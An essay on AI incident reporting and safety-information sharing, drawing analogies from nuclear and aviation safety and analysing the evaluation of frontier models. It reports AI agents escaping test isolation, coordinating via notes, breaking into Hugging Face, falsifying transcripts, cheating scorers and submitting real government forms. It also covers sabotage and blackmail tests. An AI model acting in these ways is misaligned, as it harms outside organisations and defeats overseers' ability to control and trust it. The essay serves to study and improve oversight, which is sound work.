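Neither experts nor the public in the Soviet Union took Three Mile Island particularly seriously, according to an IAEA Bulletin article by Romanov, the deputy director of a Soviet institute for nuclear information. Then, in April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe.

WANO held its founding meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, organisers said nearly all the 150 authorities running nuclear plants, from 31 countries, had come to sign its charter. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity company, told delegates it was sad that it had taken accidents to persuade them. WANO opened regional centres in Moscow, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo, so neither side had to send its reports to a body based only in the other's territory. World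 Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that WANO modelled many of its programmes on INPO's.

WANO is weaker evidence than often claimed that enemies can share safety information. The rivals agreed to cooperate during the Cold War, but most of the intrusive inspection came after it. When WANO was founded in 1989, relations between Moscow and Washington had already been improving for several years. WANO set up its programme of performance indicators in 1990. An international team carried out its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, after the Soviet Union had dissolved in December 1991.

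The operators also had less to hide than their governments did. Soviet and American plants sold electricity to different customers, and advice on running a civilian reactor had little to do with warhead design. Operators on each side still had reason to worry about the other's mistakes. The Fukushima accident later stopped an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and pushed Germany to close its plants, although neither country was involved in it.

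Sharing becomes harder when the safety technology is sensitive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety and security with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex technologies requires close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side may expose secrets when explaining how the technologies work. By this reasoning, rival AI developers could exchange a warning about a common fault more easily than a method for controlling a model.

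Politics can also restrict sharing, even among operators who have cooperated since 1989. INPO's strategy is to give WANO all its guidelines and event reports, but according to the NRC report, increasingly complex American export controls have reduced this sharing in recent years.

### Fukushima and the limits of WANO

WANO could inspect a plant and recommend changes, but no international regulator could close a plant that ignored its advice. An American utility that ignored INPO risked action by the NRC, whereas a WANO member that ignored advice faced only its own country's regulator, which might be weak.

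Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

The operator and its regulators had received warnings about large tsunamis before the Fukushima accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts while formal compliance continued. Pooling operating data does little to prevent this, because the operator already has the information and prefers not to act on it.

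WANO's reviews may also have focused on the wrong things for such an accident. INPO's 2007 list of what its teams evaluated includes operations, maintenance, chemistry and training, but has no separate heading for floods or earthquakes. INPO described WANO's reviews of American plants as similar in method. A plant could do well on most of that list even if a wave could reach its generators.

After the accident, a WANO commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries recommended changes to strengthen and restructure the organisation. In 2012, Japan's nuclear industry announced a new operators' body, modelled on INPO and with more authority than its predecessor, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. INPO was still filling gaps in 2024, when it published new principles on defending plants against external events.

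### What AI researchers take from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, treaties and the race to build the bomb, topics that have little to do with a safety consortium. Critics of the comparison point out that inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, and that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led early nuclear work.

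According to the review, a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. One example is the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead, and researchers conclude that rivals will reject AI proposals that appear to do the same. WANO avoided this problem because its members already ran their own plants and none had to give up a lead.

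Kierans and colleagues make a narrower comparison, with civilian power stations. Of the four industries they examine, they consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI, because an accident in either could cost more than any company could pay. American law caps nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, and Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards. However, a cap would not reduce the cost of a catastrophe, and people outside the industry would bear any losses the insurance did not cover.

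The comparison is weakest on agreement about the danger. After Three Mile Island, no utility doubted that a core could melt or that a meltdown anywhere would hurt its own business. Several AI developers say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what form it would take and how likely it is. A chief executive who finds a rival's worst case implausible has less reason to explain a bad grade to other chief executives.

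## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: near misses and reporting rules in frontier AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack left a huge number of records, and authorities in California, Brussels and Washington had to work out what their rules required of OpenAI. The incident therefore bears on two of the claimed differences, which are that frontier AI has no routine safety data to pool and no regulator able to support a pool.

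### The intrusion and who noticed it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model not intended for release reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and they copied four private code repositories.

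Hugging Face itself detected the attack, announced it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

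### Two months of warnings

The trouble had started on 8 May, when an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. The agent tried to break into an internal service to get the files and failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking other agents to supply it. More agents found the notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

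On 27 June, responders traced a security alarm to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

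Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signals that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The company says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know how significant the agents' messages were. It also says that the monitoring it uses on released products, which the test models ran without, would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

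An airline safety analyst would recognise the events of May and June as precursors. The logs existed, an alarm sounded and people investigated. But different teams saw different parts of what happened, much as the FAA's reviewers saw hundreds of close encounters near Washington one at a time. Pooling data with rivals doesn't solve that problem. It might still have helped if another developer had already seen agents leave each other notes and could have told OpenAI's responders to take them seriously.

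### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, and three of their staff spent six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

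Many of the agents had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were unintentionally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was unrelated to their assigned work. At least one refused, and the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong quotes that agent's reasoning that the activity was malicious.

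The investigators also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts checked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat AI logs as the equivalent of flight data, because a flight recorder can fail but the aircraft doesn't falsify the recording. A pool of AI records would need a way to show that each log was genuine.

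The investigators describe the limits of their work in detail. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the events of May, and the company's own response was also outside its scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. There was so much material that they had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they say these agents were often unreliable.

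They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, a concern that an air-crash investigator would not have. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. A LessWrong reader blamed OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these investigations would cover what the agents did, which training runs had encouraged it and whether the developer's fixes would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

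### Other developers check their records

OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to check their own logs. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and used it to describe six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

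In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September but didn't tell the police until early October, and the police complained about the delay.

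These companies already had the data. The visa applications and the police tip were in Anthropic's records for weeks or months before anyone looked for them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that other breakouts came to light only because independent researchers found them. A commenter on CircleID's essay claimed that Alibaba's engineers first mistook one of their own agents for an ordinary intruder, and traced it only by comparing the firewall's timestamps with their training records.

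The companies' reporting practices were still new. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information about an Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents, though Anthropic regularly published reports on customers who tried to misuse its models.

Routine records of AI do exist, but the AI Incident Database essay argues that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them, because of the legal exposure.

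### Can anyone count them?

Aviation's precursors are useful because analysts can divide them by flights. Doing the same with the Hugging Face attack is surprisingly awkward.

Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in these tests. The 700 attackers were 3.5% of the agents if it launched 20,000, or 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Either figure is misleading because the 700 did not decide independently to attack. Most joined through one shared message board, so it would be at least as reasonable to count one attack in one batch of tests. The same problem applies to the 20 visa applications, which all seem to have come from one repeated fault.

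Agents were also most likely to look for a way out when their tasks were impossible, so a developer that wrote its test questions more carefully could report a lower rate of escapes with the same model. To compare two companies, analysts would need to know how many runs each had made, how many of those gave the agent a reason to cheat, and how much access the agents had. The Hugging Face investigators could not publish some of their numbers because OpenAI considered them commercially sensitive.

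A company's incident count also depends on how hard it looks for incidents. OpenAI's total rose by at least six in September, which may reflect its searching more than its models' behavior. A rival with a total of zero might have incidents that went unreported, like the Army brigade near Washington whose pilots filed no hazard reports.

The use of AI agents keeps growing. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system Muse passed four million users soon after its release in September. The paper also argues that disclosures will stay unreliable because there are no standards for AI incidents.

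A few days later, three federal agencies published something close to one. NIST, which sets technical standards, joined the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA in issuing voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. In Hoefer's summary, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or security measures meant to limit it. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. A control near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

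This is an advance, and it makes some cases easy to classify. The attack on Hugging Face was a control incident, and so was the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service in late June, which affected no other company. The note of 12 May is harder to classify because the agent used credentials that OpenAI had given it and broke into nothing. One company might log the note as a near miss because agents had started to coordinate, and another might ignore it as a harmless request for a file. The words "significant" and "foreseeable" leave as much to the reviewer's judgment as "too close" did at the FAA. Developers could settle such cases by grading a shared set of past examples, as the drug companies did with their slides of rat kidneys.

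### How close was it to a catastrophe?

A precursor also has to lie on a path to the accident that people fear. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks this one did. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that the incident followed almost the same arc as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not escalate to treating humans as obstacles to overcome or seeking full control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in her own name in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

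An attack like this could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, but nobody can say how likely that is. Suppose two analysts score the attack the way the NRC scores a near miss. One estimates that agents with this much access would go on to cause a catastrophe one time in 1,000, which at a nuclear plant would make the event a significant precursor. The other estimates one time in a million, which would barely make it a precursor at all. Both analysts could have read the same 70,000 messages. They would disagree about the two escalations that Christiano says were missing, because the record contains no case of either.

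METR's list of questions for future investigations includes whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. This is the right question, and researchers can partly test it by repeatedly running the same model under changed circumstances. The NTSB can't do this with a crew that flew down the Potomac. The results would apply only to that model, and only to the extent that it behaves the same way in tests as it does outside them.

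For now, these incidents are precursors in a loose sense. Developers can use them to see which controls fail, as CAST used accident reports in its first decade, but can't use them to estimate a rate.

### The laws that already exist

California requires AI developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. Officials said that the Hugging Face attack, the biggest incident so far, did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI was only testing its models, but that can't have been the whole reason, because the law also covers internal use. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, a report must explain why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make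 of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a three-day attack on another company doesn't meet the threshold, the state will receive very few reports of near misses.

OpenAI notified the European Union, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn across the industry. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident suits finished AI systems better than the underlying models. A company's lawyers could presumably use this to claim a narrower duty to report, but the paper argues that courts should read the duty in light of its purpose, which is to give governments information that only the companies have.

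New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will add another reporting regime and a state office to run it. Matias and Zhang welcome the law but object that it selects models by the money and computing power used to train them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models on ordinary machines could drive a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers can't see what a model does once anyone can download it, so Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the deployment chain. A consortium of Boeing and Airbus would have the same gap if it left out the airlines.

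AI therefore now has a regulator, but it is still mostly true that no regulator supports sharing. The nuclear precursor programme had a law that brought in thousands of reports of minor events and analysts to study them, while California so far has only a law that brings in reports of major ones.

### The White House demand

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian article from November 2026, adds that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets any deadlines.

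President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). After Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process.

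The task force isn't a regulator, and although its demand sounded like an order, it cited no law requiring the companies to report. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), which suggests that reporting wasn't already mandatory. The companies still had reason to take the demand seriously, because the administration had said it might use existing laws against makers of unsafe products.

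By 12 November Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies are to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the listed commitments requires the companies to report incidents. The task force's 120 days end in early February if they began when Trump created it.

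In early December 2026 the federal process was still voluntary and unfinished. A bill introduced in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, but it has stalled. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities of both parties in the Congress elected in November could support mandatory reporting. He's less hopeful about a strong standalone AI law, which the president could veto.

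### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief proposes seven changes to the rules in the EU and the American states. It recommends that policymakers

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of serious incidents and serious near misses
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
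5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
7. make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and see that the whole industry gets the lessons.

Most of these address something that went wrong in July. With better attribution, Hugging Face would have known several days sooner who had attacked it. Better attribution would also help with the objection that an AI oversight body has no equivalent of radar. Once an agent leaves its developer's systems, the organisation it reaches has its own records, and Hugging Face's were good enough to expose the attack. The State Department and the Philadelphia police also received forms and messages from the agents, but seem not to have realised that an AI model had sent them.

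The first recommendation is the most disputable because it contradicts the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep near-miss reporting voluntary. OpenAI's experience partly supports both sides. A duty to report near misses can't make a company report an event that its own responders have misunderstood, but if OpenAI had owed a report on the takeover of its internal service, it might have asked harder questions before restarting the tests two days later. Mandatory and voluntary channels can also coexist. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the two as separate design choices. A workable split might be to require reports once an agent has defeated a security control, which leaves physical evidence, and to keep reports of odd behaviour, such as the notes of May, voluntary.

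### The Shared AI Findings Exchange and the missing immunity

The Linux Foundation's proposed exchange, SAFE, is the nearest thing to a consortium for this purpose. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted it. If SAFE's deadline of four business days starts when a company discovers an incident, it would not have shortened the roughly two months Anthropic took to find the false police tip.

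In his essay for CircleID, Accascina also asks who would have access to the lessons. NASA's database is open to every pilot, whereas SAFE's draft says only that it may eventually publish some findings. He wants publication to be the default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions, and he doesn't want the company whose system failed to decide alone what is safe to publish.

The main objection to SAFE is still that it can't offer the immunity pilots get. That immunity comes from the FAA rather than NASA, because the FAA has the power to punish pilots and promised in advance to hold back. The Linux Foundation has no such power, but the Justice Department does. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the department has set up an AI task force, which will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI. Hoefer points out that a candid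 report shows what engineers knew and when, so it could be as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to another developer.

In November the White House task force seemed to offer some liability relief, but accounts of it conflict. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-powered attack has overwhelmed, which would protect Hugging Face but not OpenAI. CNA's account of the same meeting is closer to Geller's, since it mentions protecting operators of critical infrastructure who come forward. Either way, the task force was advising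 agencies, which doesn't stop a private victim from suing.

A 2015 American law already provides a related safe harbour for businesses that share data about cyberattacks with each other and the government. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the law was due to lapse in December 2026 and that 35 industry groups were lobbying Congress to extend it. Even a popular safe harbour for victims of attacks needs repeated renewal, so a new one for the companies whose models carry out the attacks looks harder to pass.

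Immunity for AI developers may not need to be so broad. The pilots' immunity excludes accidents, so a similar promise to AI developers would exclude the attack on Hugging Face. It would cover the failed break-in of 8 May and the notes that followed, which hurt nobody outside the company. Lawmakers would forgive much less, and in return they would get the reports that could have prevented the attack.

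Some organization would still have to fill NASA's role. The obvious federal candidate is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, where Christiano used to work. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre has about $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer might reasonably hesitate to report its near misses to the centre while other parts of the government are deciding whom to prosecute.

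## Measuring frontier models: the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate and tests between rivals

Twelve days before OpenAI's test agents reached the public internet in July 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models those agents ran on. METR's estimates of how long a task the model could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. To pool results like this one, rival developers would have to agree on what the numbers meant, and the numbers would have to stay accurate long enough to be worth sharing. Sceptics think neither condition holds in frontier AI.

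### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about half of the jobs that take a programmer two hours, and it might finish one in ten minutes.

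METR has a collection of software tasks, some of which take a person minutes and others days. It times skilled people on some of the tasks, lets the model attempt them all, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. An invented model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

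The method is weakest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. If people needed only half the time METR estimated, the horizon of a model in that range would also be about half as long. METR also found that the trend over time depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

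### Three answers for one model

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

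| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how one set of results can produce such different answers. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if analysts exclude those five attempts. With β at 1, the curve gives a horizon of t × s/(1 − s), where t is the task length in hours and s is the success rate. The horizon is then about 7, 64 or 24 hours, respectively.

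Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it never did. Discarding the attempts may leave a set of tasks that is too easy, because a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

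The scoring rule also determines how Sol ranks against rival models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. The two estimates differ by a factor of 24, or about four and a half doublings. In METR's original data, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the gap between the estimates equals more than two and a half years of progress.

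The sceptics are therefore right that this measure is unsettled, and METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. But a rough measurement can still support a decision when the threshold is far enough away. METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It also judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, which put the model below OpenAI's highest danger level for self-improvement.

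METR based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, so the outside check depended partly on the company's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Developers could agree on one scoring rule, or an outside body could impose one, as the FDA's reviewers did for poisoned rats whose kidneys looked healthy. Developers could also publish all three figures, as METR did, which is less tidy but more transparent.

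### What "Critical" means at OpenAI and at Anthropic

Ratings would be easier for a consortium to share than raw scores, since members can judge from a rating how worried to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets thresholds but does not name them in the same way.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
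|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or runs equipment that makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help | The model can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to build and use a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 |
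| Hacking | Critical: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal | No threshold in the table |

The two companies' levels for known weapons are close enough that a warning from one would make sense to the other, but their levels for new weapons don't match. OpenAI would give a Critical rating to a model that could run an automated laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen without human help. The same model would not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers only new weapons. Translating from Anthropic's threshold to OpenAI's probably works better, because a model that lets a team of recent PhDs do without a world-class specialist should also enable an expert to develop a new threat.

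Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's cybersecurity levels, so if OpenAI told a consortium that a model was Critical for cybersecurity, the consortium could not translate that rating into Anthropic's terms. Anthropic does test its models' hacking abilities, and those tests accidentally led to break-ins at three outside organisations.

The ratings also rest partly on judgment. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded from further evidence that Astra met the threshold. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic had called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. Astra met the Critical threshold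 less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

The definitions also keep changing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. It issued the second partly because readers had found the policy's threshold for automated AI research unclear. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already describes the same danger in another way, referring to large-scale, sophisticated attacks and to lower barriers for attackers. A shared rating would need to include the name and date of the document it is based on.

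Companies could avoid much of this trouble by sharing the findings behind a rating. In November, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. A rival that rejects OpenAI's definition of Critical can still check whether a flaw in Firefox is real. Rivals can't check biological risk this way, because nobody can ethically test whether a novice could make and use a weapon with a model's help.

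### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals have already tested each other's models without first agreeing on a measure. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models through the developer API. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests could run. They shared the results with each other to catch misunderstandings before publishing them on 27 August.

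*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini. For comparison, it ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most laborious test, a version of Claude played an auditor that made up a situation and tried to draw the model being tested into bad behaviour. Scores for cooperation with harmful requests came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Claude also did the scoring, in most cases without being told whose model it was scoring.

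GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as requests for bomb recipes, when their instructions encouraged it. The o3 model behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most of the tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users and praising them too much. Models from both companies sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.

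OpenAI (2025) found different faults in Claude. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. The Claude models were very good at keeping a password secret, but worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

Neither company presented these results as a ranking, with good reason. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude. In many of the tests, OpenAI's models had to request tools in an unfamiliar text format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. The software also failed to preserve the models' private reasoning between turns. In a test of secret sabotage, which required completing a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much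 more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that gap to the handicap on OpenAI's models, which made Claude look more dangerous by comparison.

Other tests were harder on the models of the company that designed them. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. OpenAI had built a test of conflicting instructions from attacks on its own models, and Claude did best on it. A consortium therefore couldn't correct the scores by lowering those of whichever company ran the test.

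Automatic grading also introduced errors. After reading the jailbreak results, OpenAI's staff concluded that these errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader often marked a response as a failure when the model had politely redirected the user, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. OpenAI found the problem only because people read the transcripts, which a large pool would have difficulty doing for every result.

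Bowman and colleagues suggest reading the blackmail tests as existence proofs, which show that a model will do something under certain conditions but not how its rate compares with another model's. Such results are still useful to a rival. OpenAI learned that two of its most widely used models would help plan an attack, and it could act on that without a common scale for comparing models.

### The proposed cross-testing agreement

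Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because joint work takes a lot of organising and the testers have to learn the quirks of models they don't normally use. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run would reach more developers.

The two companies nevertheless considered a more formal arrangement. On 22 September, Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping each other's data. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Chinese-language article relaying The Information, places the talks earlier in the year and adds that the deal would exclude unreleased models. It was unclear whether the companies had settled the terms, and neither would comment. No signed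 agreement seems to have become public by early December, so proponents of a consortium can't cite the proposed deal as a working example.

Even a signed deal on these terms would have missed much of the danger in July, because it wouldn't have covered the unreleased research model or the unmonitored test runs behind the Hugging Face attack. The promise not to keep data could also cause problems for a pool. If it covered transcripts, a tester couldn't compare a new model's behavior with last year's conversations.

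Outside evaluators can get deeper access. METR saw Sol's unedited reasoning and tested a version with fewer safeguards. But companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that companies were discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

### How long a result stays useful

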